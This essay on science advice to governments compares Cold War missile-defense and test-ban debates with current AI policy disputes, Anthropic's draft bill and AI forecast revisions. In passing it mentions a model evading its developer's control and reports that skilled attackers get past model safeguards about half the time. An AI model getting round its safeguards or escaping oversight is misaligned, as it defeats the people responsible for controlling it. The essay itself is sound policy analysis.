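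On 4 January 1967 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, brought both sides of the missile defense debate to President Johnson. Those present included all four men who had served as science adviser since 1957 (Killian, Kistiakowsky, Jerome Wiesner and Donald Hornig) and all three who had run Pentagon research (Herbert York, Harold Brown and John Foster). The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists three choices: do nothing, build a "thin" system against a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch, or protect 25 cities against the Soviet Union. McNamara estimated that the thin system would cost $4.2 billion, plus a likely overrun of 25 to 50 percent, and the large one $40 billion over ten years.

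General Earle Wheeler, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, wanted the large system. He conceded that it could not stop every attack, but expected it to save many people and make Soviet leaders more cautious in a crisis. The science advisers then spoke in order of seniority. Killian called anything beyond the thin system "extremely dangerous". Kistiakowsky expected an arms race that would end all hope of arms control. Wiesner, who had spent much of his career on defensive systems, said that the offense would always win and that a nuclear war would kill more people if both sides had defenses, because each side would build too many missiles in response. Hornig reported that three advisory panels had reviewed the subject, and he concluded that an effective defense was not feasible. York said "Let's do nothing now", but wanted research to continue.

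Johnson said in summary that the Chiefs wanted a full system and the scientists said no, but that if he built anything, it should be the thin system, which might help negotiations with Moscow. His summary partly reflected what he had heard. Kistiakowsky and York had opposed even the thin system, and Wiesner saw no need for one against China. But Killian, though unpersuaded, had called it the most sensible first step if politics required one, and Hornig had leaned toward a limited system if it would help the negotiations.

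Politics soon did require one. On 14 September Nixon, preparing to run for president, threatened to make missile defense an issue in the 1968 election. Four days later McNamara announced the thin system, in a speech that argued mostly against a larger one. He cited all seven scientists as opponents of a defense against a Soviet attack. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel complain in *Advice and Dissent* that he told only half the truth, because all of them except Foster had also opposed the system he was announcing. The White House record supports this for some of them, but Killian's and Hornig's opposition was conditional, and the record contains no remarks by Brown or Foster.

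Killian and Hornig had been honest about their second choice, as a good broker should be. But a president under pressure may treat an adviser's second choice as permission. It would have been safer to say "I advise against this" and to put any fallback, with its conditions, in a separate note.

The scientists' forecast of an arms race was right on the main point. Both countries later put several warheads on each missile, and the United States did so partly to make sure it could get through a Soviet defense.

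### From the White House to the Senate

In March 1968 Garwin and Hans Bethe published *Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems* in *Scientific American*. In *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”*, Garwin later described it as a physics-based public summary of their work on PSAC panels. They explained how cheaply an attacker could defeat the planned system. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead, so radar may be unable to tell them apart. Air slows the balloons as they fall, separating them from the warheads, but by then the defender has very little time and needs short-range interceptors near every target. In an invented example, ten missiles each release one warhead and 19 balloons. A defender with 100 interceptors that never miss can hit only half of the 200 objects, so about five warheads get through.

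In March 1969, before the new Nixon administration had taken a public position, Senator Albert Gore's subcommittee began hearings on missile defense. Bethe, Killian, Kistiakowsky and York testified against Johnson's system. On 14 March Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, a plan to protect missile silos. Safeguard used much the same equipment but moved it away from the suburbs, where residents had objected to living beside nuclear weapons.

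The scientists stated both technical and strategic objections. According to Primack and von Hippel, many opponents hoped the technical ones would be more persuasive to Congress, and the debate increasingly concentrated on them. That came close to stealth advocacy, because in 1967 the scientists' case had centered on the arms race. If a senator had asked whether they would support a defense that worked, Wiesner and Kistiakowsky would probably have said no.

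The administration treated its advisers worse. It consulted PSAC on Safeguard three days after Nixon had announced his decision. When Senator William Fulbright asked for independent scientists who supported the system, the Pentagon sent eight names. Gore invited four of them, and three came, including Edward Teller. They endorsed the idea of missile defense without trying to rebut the technical objections. One of the three, Gordon MacDonald, belonged to PSAC. Almost all the other members opposed Safeguard, but the administration asked them to keep their views confidential.

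Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard also said he had talked to the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Two days later, Panofsky testified that they had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He then argued against the system. In 1970 Foster told senators that a panel that included opponents of Safeguard had reported that the equipment would "do the job". Two of the panel's members, Marvin Goldberger and Sidney Drell, denied this. The Pentagon later released the report, which showed that the panel thought a cheaper defense of the silos was possible.

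PSAC's specialists had reached a similar conclusion in private. In a memo to Henry Kissinger, *PSAC Strategic Military Panel Comments on Minuteman ABM Defense*, Lynn (1970) summarized their view that Safeguard's components were inferior to alternatives the Army was studying for defending missiles against a sophisticated attack. The public hearings thus gave senators an assessment close to the one Nixon's staff already had.

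Bridger is too generous in crediting the scientists with turning Congress against the program. The Senate kept Safeguard alive by one vote in 1969, and Congress paid for the first sites. Wiesner himself claimed less, saying in 1972 that the country had wasted a couple of billion dollars instead of 40 or 50 billion, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors: Why So Much Secrecy*.

### Did dissent kill PSAC?

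Garwin also chaired a panel on the supersonic transport, an airliner that the government was paying companies to develop. The panel concluded in 1969 that the plane would be uneconomic and intolerably noisy. The White House kept the report secret, and DuBridge wrote to a congressman that it would be "unfortunate" to leave the impression that the report was highly critical. Garwin testified against the plane in 1970. Holdren and colleagues stress that he always spoke as an individual, while Bridger writes that Garwin also revealed that PSAC's review had gone against the administration. Congress ended the project in 1971, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars on it.

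In the fall of 1972, PSAC's members met to discuss how to improve their relations with the president. Stever (2002) recalls in *In War and Peace* that the physicist Luis Alvarez came out saying "We've been fired". Nixon announced the change in January 1973.

Several accounts blame public dissent. In *Presidential Science Advice*, a memo for a White House aide, Simmons (1975) called PSAC's part in the SST fight "most damaging" and thought scientists' willingness to speak out on this and other issues had been the greatest difficulty of the later years. *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, in Peace Magazine, gives Garwin's testimony a significant share of the blame. Primack and von Hippel called frustration with advisers like him "partly responsible".

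Stever, who directed the National Science Foundation and inherited some of the advisers' work, thought it "simplistic" to blame the missile dispute for PSAC's abolition. In his account, the National Security Council's staff had grown and taken over the subjects on which PSAC had built its reputation, while PSAC had moved into food, pollution and energy, where its advice was less decisive. Simmons gives a similar account and adds that Johnson's White House came to see Hornig as a lobbyist for research budgets. The two accounts are not fully independent, since Stever quotes a passage that also appears in Simmons's memo. But Nixon also abolished the National Aeronautics and Space Council and an emergency-planning office at the same time, though neither had embarrassed him in the Senate.

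Nixon had little use for PSAC, and dissent by its members probably made him want to get rid of it. The missile fight alone doesn't explain this well, since he won the crucial vote. The SST fight explains it better, because he lost and a sitting member had helped to defeat him. PSAC might have survived if its members had stayed silent, but they would have gone on advising a president who asked for their views after making up his mind. Later presidents did lose something, because they had seen how an adviser's private work could help their opponents in Congress.

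### When the president wanted scientists to testify

In August 1963, six years before Safeguard, scientists argued over the Limited Test Ban Treaty at Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings without any such damage. Teller, who had once worried about getting a letter past Killian to Eisenhower, had hours to make his case in public.

He argued that the treaty would endanger the country by stopping it from learning how to defend itself against missiles. Soviet tests in 1961 and 1962 might already have taught Moscow how nuclear explosions affect radars and incoming warheads, he said, and Americans could not catch up without testing in the atmosphere. The United States did lack some of that knowledge, so the treaty's supporters could not simply dismiss his argument.

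McNamara and Brown replied that the hardest problems in missile defense were telling warheads from decoys, tracking many objects at once and reacting fast enough. Work on these problems did not require nuclear explosions in the air, and engineers could develop warheads through underground tests and design around the remaining uncertainty. Kistiakowsky and York, both former members of PSAC, supported the treaty. York told the senators that American military power had grown steadily since the war while American security had declined. At the weapons laboratories, the director of Los Alamos favored the treaty, but Foster, who then ran Livermore, was doubtful. The Joint Chiefs accepted it on condition that the government kept up vigorous underground testing and stayed ready to resume the banned tests.

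The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Teller's warning about missile defense proved partly wrong. In 1971 the government tested the warhead for Safeguard's long-range interceptor underground in Alaska, so the treaty had not prevented its development. But as he had feared, nobody could test a complete system among real nuclear explosions.

York and Kistiakowsky doubted missile defense in both debates. Their testimony helped Kennedy in 1963 and hurt Nixon in 1969. Killian's rule would have allowed them to testify in 1963 but not in 1969, had they still been members. A legislature that hears only from advisers who agree with the president can't learn much from their agreement. Teller worked for a government laboratory when he testified against Kennedy's treaty, and he kept his job.

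### Open letters and a California bill

AI researchers have mostly argued in public without first arguing in private. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute used an open letter to ask every lab to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio and thousands of others signed it, but no leading lab announced such a pause. That May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. They could agree partly because it included no policy proposal and no estimate of how likely extinction was.

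In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed a more demanding statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The heads of the leading labs did not sign.

Opponents have written statements too. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and investor, signed one organized by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. They argued that open models make AI safer because outsiders can examine them, and that hasty regulation could leave a few companies in control. Meta, which gave away its models, stood to gain from that position. Critics of the extinction statement suspected lab heads of wanting rules that smaller rivals could not afford. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong. Since people choose whether to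 sign, a long list of names cannot show what share of experts agree.

Advocacy became more specific in 2024, when California's legislature considered SB 1047. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

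Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote in support of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, calling it the bare minimum for effective regulation. They thought the danger was serious enough to act on before anyone could measure it well. Researchers, mostly from the University of California, wrote to oppose the bill because they feared companies would stop releasing the open models that academic work depends on. They also considered forecasts of catastrophic risk too unscientific to write into law. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had co-founded an AI company, made a similar case in the press.

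The two sides made different forecasts of how developers of open models would respond to the threat of a lawsuit, and they disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof. A legislator could have asked Li whether she would support the bill if it exempted open models, and asked Bengio whether it would still be worth passing with that exemption. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting among other things that it singled out expensive models whether or not people used them for anything risky. He then appointed a small group of experts, including Li, to study the subject, and in 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, based mainly on transparency.

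### Anthropic's essays and its bill

Company heads know more about their models than almost any outsider, and have more money at stake. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up. His second essay, published on 30 November, proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

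Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage reprinted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he called this delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he presents the size of the risk as something that developers and governments can change through their choices. He thinks the right choices would make it very small. He rejects a complete halt because authoritarian states might then build AI first and people would lose its benefits.

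Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the essay but thinks it doesn't go far enough. He argues that making the risk very small would require an international agreement, because it would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause research now and negotiate. He and his colleagues estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both figures could be fair, because six weeks is a real sacrifice for one company, but its other research and its rivals' training continue in the meantime.

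In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had objected, in response to the first essay, that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thought the industry should not police itself, even if Amodei was sincere. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to matter less once Democrats control Congress in January.

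Anthropic had meanwhile been making a different proposal in private, in a draft bill it shared with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

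*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the company's draft bill much weaker than one already before Congress, and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that legislators had asked what the company's published framework would look like as a bill. He said the draft did not include everything the company wanted, and that the ideas about pacing were too new to have been put into legal language. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had promised to rewrite part of the text.

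Cimino's explanation is plausible, since the first essay appeared only a month before the leak. It is also normal to show legislators a draft in private. The better criticism comes from Mowshowitz (2026), who worried in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft would serve as an anchor. A legislator who thinks of Anthropic as the cautious company may take its bill as the most that safety could require, when it was closer to what the company thought Congress might pass. Killian's second choice had the same effect in 1967. Anthropic could have prevented much of the confusion by stating on the first page whether the text was its best policy or its minimum.

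### When the chair also campaigns

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, neither of which is supposed to recommend policies. He also signed the two 2023 statements, the letter for SB 1047 and the 2025 call for a ban. A skeptical minister may reasonably wonder whether his campaigning influences the assessments.

Bengio's defenders can point out that more than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). In announcing it, he and his colleagues state that these experts "collectively had full discretion" over its content. The chapter on loss of control treats skeptics politely and recommends no ban. His views are also public, which makes him an open advocate rather than a stealthy one. If everyone who had taken a position were barred from chairing, governments would have to choose among people who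 had thought less about the subject or had kept their opinions to themselves.

But "collectively" is a little misleading, because the chair makes the final decisions on disputed passages and on scope. There were good reasons to limit the 2026 edition to emerging risks at the frontier, but someone worried mainly about catastrophe would choose the same limit, and reviewers can't find such a bias by checking individual sentences.

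A chair's known leaning also affects how much a finding should change readers' minds. In an invented example, a neutral chair would report serious danger 80 percent of the time if it existed and 20 percent of the time if it didn't, so his warning would multiply the odds of danger by four. A chair inclined to worry might report danger 90 percent of the time if it existed and 50 percent if it didn't. His warning would multiply the odds by only 1.8, but his reassurance would divide them by five, compared with four for the neutral chair. With a skeptical chair, a warning would change the odds more and a reassurance less.

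Bengio can keep his opinions but could stop endorsing particular bills while he is chair, which is what Paul Doty wanted of the scientists who would advise congressional committees on missile defense. He could also let a deputy who disagrees with him about the risk of catastrophe decide the report's scope and settle disputes over the most contested chapters. He would lose some influence, but readers who distrust his campaigning would have less reason to dismiss the report.

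### What to disclose with a recommendation

An adviser who moves from findings to a recommendation should mark the place. Up to that point she is reporting what the evidence shows and how far her colleagues agree. After it, she is also relying on her own view of what is worth giving up, and she should state it as a number where she can. If a policy costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk of a disaster that would cost *D*, it is worth adopting on average when the probability of the disaster exceeds

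*C* / (*r* × *D*).

If a policy costs $20 billion and halves the risk of a $1 trillion disaster, its expected savings exceed its cost only when the risk is above 4 percent. An adviser who puts the risk at 10 percent should tell the minister that figure, mention the respected colleague who says 2 percent, and explain that she would not recommend the policy below 4 percent. The minister can then see that the choice depends on whose estimate to believe. If the adviser would want the policy even at 1 percent, because she gives extra weight to deaths or to irreversible harm, she should say that instead.

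The official also needs some facts about the adviser:

- In what capacity she is speaking, and whether the panel she sits on has taken a position.
- Any money, job or shares that depend on the decision, and any campaign or bill she has supported.
- Which options she considered and rejected, and whether this recommendation is her first choice or a compromise.
- Whether she has given different advice in private. If secrecy prevents her from describing it, she can at least say that it exists.
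- What evidence would make her withdraw the recommendation.

Experts who recommend waiting should give the official the same information. Doing nothing, as York advised in 1967, was also a policy, and his advice rested on his judgment that the Soviet system was too ineffective to worry about yet.

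## Revising the advice when new evidence arrives

Advice such as York's goes out of date when the facts change or when someone measures them better. The experts' agreed estimate on test-ban detection lasted about ten weeks. The American government then took almost four years to work out how wrong the estimate had been and in which direction.

### The bargain at Geneva

In July 1958, scientists from Western and Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to design an international network for policing a test ban. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories, a member of PSAC, led the Americans, and Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, describe the three designs they considered:

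| Design | Control posts | What it could do underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | By Western estimates, identify 5 percent of 1-kiloton tests, 50 percent of 5-kiloton tests and 90 percent of 20-kiloton tests |
| American | About 650 | Identify 90 percent of 1-kiloton tests |
| Western compromise | About 170, plus ships | Recognize as natural 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton test, but few as weak as a 1-kiloton test |

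Fisk suggested a report that listed all three designs with their strengths and limits, but Fedorov would accept only one. Fisk then asked Washington whether the compromise left a risk that the United States could accept, and got no answer. The two sides adopted the compromise anyway on 11 August. They estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year as strong as a 5-kiloton test would remain unidentified, and inspectors might have to visit those sites. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty based on the experts' report. For the next three years, diplomats started from the number of posts.

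The underground figures rested almost entirely on the Rainier test of 1957, though the Soviet scientists also used data from TNT explosions. For tests at high altitude, the experts had no explosion to work from, and they declined to recommend a system. One explosion isn't much better than none, because it can't show how signals grow with yield or how much they vary between kinds of rock. Seismologists put Rainier's magnitude at 4.25, give or take 0.4. By the modern formula relating magnitude to yield, an error of 0.4 changes the yield by a factor of 3.4, so a threshold of 5 kilotons could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 17 kilotons.

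The Bethe report had warned in March that explosions in other kinds of ground might give weaker signals than the Rainier test had. Scientists can easily correct an ordinary estimate when such a warning comes true. But once two governments have bargained over a number, each will suspect the other of using new data to reopen the negotiations.

### Hardtack II

That autumn the United States fired eight underground shots in Nevada as part of a series called Hardtack II. The most useful to seismologists were Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons). Blanca went off on 30 October, the day before the treaty negotiations opened.

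The new shots revealed a mistake in Rainier's magnitude. Seismologists had calculated it from seven stations and left out three others, at similar distances, whose failure to record anything was evidence of a weak signal. The same seven stations put Blanca at 5.0 and Logan at 4.6, whereas a larger set of seventeen gave 4.8 and 4.4. The seven stations' estimates were therefore about 0.2 too high, and American scientists cut Rainier's magnitude to 4.06. An explosion of any given size now resembled a smaller earthquake than before. Because smaller earthquakes are more common, the government estimated that about twice as many would match each explosion.

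The news about first motion, the experts' one accepted way of telling earthquakes from explosions, was worse. To read its direction reliably, a station needed a signal three times as strong as the background noise, rather than twice. In August the experts had expected to identify 90 percent of earthquakes at the 5-kiloton level. In January 1959 the United States reported a tenfold increase in the number left unidentified. Doubling the number of earthquakes would only double that number, so the unidentified share also had to rise from a tenth to a half.

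Killian asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner whether better equipment could repair the damage. The panel estimated the number of earthquakes a year, on all the continents, that the network would fail to identify:

| Estimate | As strong as 5 kilotons or more | 10 kilotons or more | 20 kilotons or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts, August 1958 | 20–100 | – | – |
| Same network, with the Hardtack II data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
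| With the panel's improvements | 300 | 40 | 15 |

An official could read the new threshold from this table. The experts had accepted 20 to 100 unidentified earthquakes a year. The network would now leave that many unidentified at a threshold of 20 kilotons instead of 5, or 10 kilotons with the panel's proposed improvements. These were 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10, and other ways of recognizing earthquakes besides first motion. If the noise at each instrument is independent, averaging ten times as many instruments reduces the noise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The panel also asked for a research program costing more than $52 million over two years.

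Eisenhower reportedly "blew his stack" when he heard about the new data, but he insisted on telling the Soviets and the public. On 5 January 1959 the American delegation presented the conclusions in Geneva without a proposal for dealing with them, partly because State Department officials thought the agencies in Washington could never agree on one. The Soviet delegate called the data a pretext for ten times as many inspection teams. Two Soviet scientists correctly wrote in *Pravda* that the change in Rainier's magnitude was within the margin of error. PSAC had approved the new figure, but some members later thought they had acted too hastily.

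Strauss noted that Edward Teller had warned him in July, before any of these shots, that the American scientists going to Geneva did not know accurately how detectable underground tests were.

### Albert Latter's big hole

After the conference, Teller asked scientists at Livermore and the RAND Corporation to look for ways to hide a test from the network. Most of their ideas were fanciful, such as a container that would expand like a lung. Shortly before PSAC visited the laboratory in January 1959, the RAND physicist Albert Latter found a serious one.

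A bomb buried in solid rock crushes the rock around it and pushes it permanently outward, which sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large cavity, the hot gas can spread out before it presses on the walls. The average pressure is then roughly

*p* = (γ − 1) × *E*/*V*,

where *E* is the energy of the bomb, *V* is the volume of the cavity, and γ − 1, which depends on the gas, is about 0.2 for very hot air. If the pressure is low enough, the walls flex and spring back like a rubber ball instead of breaking, and the wave is much weaker.

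Latter's theory called for a spherical hole 360 feet across and 3,000 feet underground to hide a 10-kiloton test. The explosion would produce a pressure of about 120 atmospheres in the hole, less than the roughly 200 atmospheres exerted by the weight of the rock above. Latter calculated that this would weaken the signal by a factor of 300. A 6-kiloton test in a hole about 300 feet across would then look like an ordinary explosion of 20 tons, far too small for the Geneva network to identify. But even for a 10-kiloton test, a country would have to secretly remove about 700,000 cubic meters of rock.

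Hans Bethe had presented a paper at Geneva that seemed to prove that an underground nuclear test could not be muffled by setting it off in a large hole. Latter showed that Bethe's calculation did not apply if the hole was big enough. Bethe and the rest of the President's Science Advisory Committee immediately accepted the theory in general terms, and Bethe then estimated that the hole might reduce the seismic signal by a factor of as much as 700. Although he favored a test ban and the theory weakened the case for one, he helped explain it to the Soviets later that year and told them that his original calculations were "not correct".

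The government was less open. The Berkner panel had heard the estimates of 300 and 700, but in its published findings it mentioned only a reduction by "a factor of ten or more". The government kept Latter's theory from the public until December 1959, partly for fear of teaching the Soviets how to cheat. For most of that year, the public argued about the Hardtack II data while the government's scientists worried more about decoupling. Opponents of a ban therefore couldn't make their best argument in public, where supporters could have responded to it.

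### Two readings of the same data

In late November 1959, scientists from both sides returned to Geneva to discuss the new evidence. The Soviet delegation apparently had orders not to accept anything that made detection look harder than it had in 1958. The Americans had no such instructions, but Fisk said they had tried to be "as careful and as conservative as we could", which pushed them toward judging detection to be harder.

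Some of the quarrel was about equipment. The Soviets complained that the seismographs used for Hardtack II were not the kind the 1958 experts had recommended. The two sides then discovered that the English and Russian texts of the 1958 report could be read as specifying different instruments. The Americans built a seismograph to the Soviet specification and set it up in Oklahoma beside one of their own. Within eight hours a small earthquake showed that the American type was much better at recording first motion. The Soviet scientists still maintained that the Hardtack II readings were irrelevant.

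The readings varied widely. The Americans averaged all of them, while the Soviets left out the extremes and some others, and concluded that fewer earthquakes would resemble explosions, not more. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth 1998) describes a disagreement along national lines, which slightly oversimplifies it. The British supported the Americans on most points, but not on Rainier's magnitude or the number of earthquakes.

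The argument about magnitudes mattered less than either side thought. Wolfgang Panofsky, one of the American delegates, told Congress the following April that good counts of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. The uncertainty about how many occurred in the Soviet Union was therefore much larger than the change the delegations had disputed. Before revising a number, an adviser should compare the correction with the uncertainty in the rest of the calculation.

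The talks ended on 18 December with an agreed list of possible improvements and three separate statements about everything else.

### What research could not decide

In the spring of 1959, Killian advised Eisenhower that, without further tests, nobody could firmly estimate how well the network would detect underground explosions (*Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower*). He suggested banning atmospheric tests first and extending the ban underground "when controls adequate to detect such tests become technically available". The plan was sensible, but he didn't say what size of explosion the controls would have to detect, so opponents could always say the controls were not yet adequate.

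PSAC was blunter in a 1960 presentation to Eisenhower, a copy of which Secretary of State Herter sent to the head of the Atomic Energy Commission (*Letter From Herter to McCone*). The committee supported more seismic research but warned that it would not change "the nature of the political decision" the government would face two years later. Below some size, probably smaller than at present, nobody would be able to tell an explosion from an earthquake. The government would have to accept that risk, demand a bigger network or go back to testing small weapons.

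The committee also worried that the research might wreck the treaty it was meant to help. The program, called Project Vela, was to include nuclear explosions. If the Soviets would not agree on safeguards for these, PSAC wanted to use only chemical explosives. Eisenhower took a harder line in July 1960, deciding to let the Soviets inspect the devices and to start the program alone if they refused, according to the *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* in Foreign Relations of the United States. Vice President Nixon thought September and October would be good months politically, but PSAC feared that too early a date would ruin the first shot's scientific value. The United States set off no nuclear explosions for this research before the moratorium on testing collapsed in September 1961.

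By mid-1962 Vela was producing mostly encouraging results. Using records from 1932 and 1936, American scientists had expected about 100 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, and 600 above magnitude 4. The new figures were 40 and 170. Seismometers also turned out to be five to ten times as sensitive in deep holes as on the surface. But the results also confirmed the Bethe report's concern about the ground. An explosion in alluvium, a loose sediment, gave a signal only a seventh as strong as one in tuff, the volcanic rock around Rainier, and a fourteenth as strong as one in granite.

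The better figures allowed the Americans to ask for fewer inspections. They had wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory but now considered 8 to 10 enough, and President Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. Burr and Montford quote his later explanation that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". Better seismometers could not have resolved that objection. The 1963 treaty, which the Senate approved despite Teller's opposition at the hearings, did not ban underground tests.

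### Who was right?

Latter was right about the physics, but his estimate of a 300-fold reduction in the signal was too high. In 1966 the United States set off a 380-ton device in a cavity left by an earlier nuclear test in a Mississippi salt dome. The signal was about 70 times weaker than that of an ordinary buried explosion of the same size. Ten years later the Soviet Union fired roughly 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity too small to muffle it fully. That signal was only about 12 times weaker, and foreign stations recorded it.

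The alarm over Hardtack II was mostly mistaken. Burr and Montford say the Americans were wrong to conclude that the 1958 experts had significantly understated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes. Seismologists later learned to compare P-waves with surface waves, which works much better than relying on first motion.

Countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has not entered into force. Its monitoring network is designed to have 170 seismic stations, which is coincidentally about the number of land posts in the Geneva plan. In 2002, a National Academy of Sciences committee judged that, once the network was complete, no country could be confident of hiding an underground test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons, even by decoupling. In 2006, when it was only partly built, the network detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than a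 kiloton.

Fedorov had always said that science would make detection easier, and he was right, though his government needed him to say so. Teller was right that the Geneva scientists had claimed more than they knew, but wrong to conclude from this that a complete ban was unworkable, except perhaps for very small tests.

The Americans twice put too much confidence in a figure based on too little evidence. In August 1958 they relied on one explosion for a figure that two governments would treat as fixed. In January 1959 they replaced it with a figure based on three explosions in the same kind of rock and earthquake records from the 1930s, and presented the new figure with almost as much confidence.

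### Keeping AI advice up to date

Seismologists had years to resolve this, but AI models can change substantially between one annual report and the next. In October 2025 the UK government published the first Key Update to the International AI Safety Report, a shorter document issued between full editions. Yoshua Bengio wrote in its foreword that important changes can happen within months, and sometimes weeks. The update covered models that reason step by step and work alone for longer, and what these advances meant for biological risks, cybersecurity and human oversight.

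In November, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *Second Key Update* that at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. They also found that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time.

Such updates would help officials more if each began by listing the statements from the last full edition that no longer hold. A minister who has already acted on that edition mainly needs to know which decisions to reopen. This need is greater since the 2026 edition, because Bengio and colleagues describe uncertainty about emerging risks as high.

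Faster updates cannot remove the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, which the AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". If a safeguard costs *C* a year, waiting a year for better evidence is worthwhile only when

*C* > *p* × *L*,

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real and *L* is the expected extra damage from starting a year late if it is. With a cost of $20 billion and a probability of 10 percent, waiting makes sense if a late start would add less than $200 billion in damage. If AI progress doubles in speed, a year's delay allows as much change as two years used to, so *L* may rise even though nobody has changed their mind about *p*. The calculation also assumes that the evidence will arrive and will settle the matter. PSAC's warning in 1960 was that it might not.

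The January 2025 edition mentioned two ways to ease the dilemma. Early-warning systems can trigger specific safeguards when evidence of danger appears, and regulators can require developers to produce evidence of safety before they release a model. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did something similar voluntarily. According to the second Key Update, they strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons.

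### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in public throughout 2026, so outsiders can follow its reasoning. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and they felt somewhat more confident.

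Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their minds. METR, the independent evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which matches the group's figure. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) acknowledged that even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

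The forecasting group Sentinel revised its date too, as reported by Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The main changes were:

| Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | The most bullish author gave a 50 percent chance before 2029 | All the authors think it likely in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down |
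| Sentinel: superhuman AI | 2031 | About 2028 |

Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that before 2028 AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks.

They deserve credit for publishing the 4 percent figure, which many forecasters would have left out. They also checked their new forecast with several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so it is more than a reaction to one number. But their main evidence covers only one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration there were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, which would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4.

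How far an official should follow them depends on how reliable the measurement is. Suppose she gives the group's old model an 80 percent chance of being right, and gives 20 percent to a faster model in which such a speed-up was an even bet. If METR's estimate is certainly correct, the probability of the faster model rises to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.04) = 76 percent.

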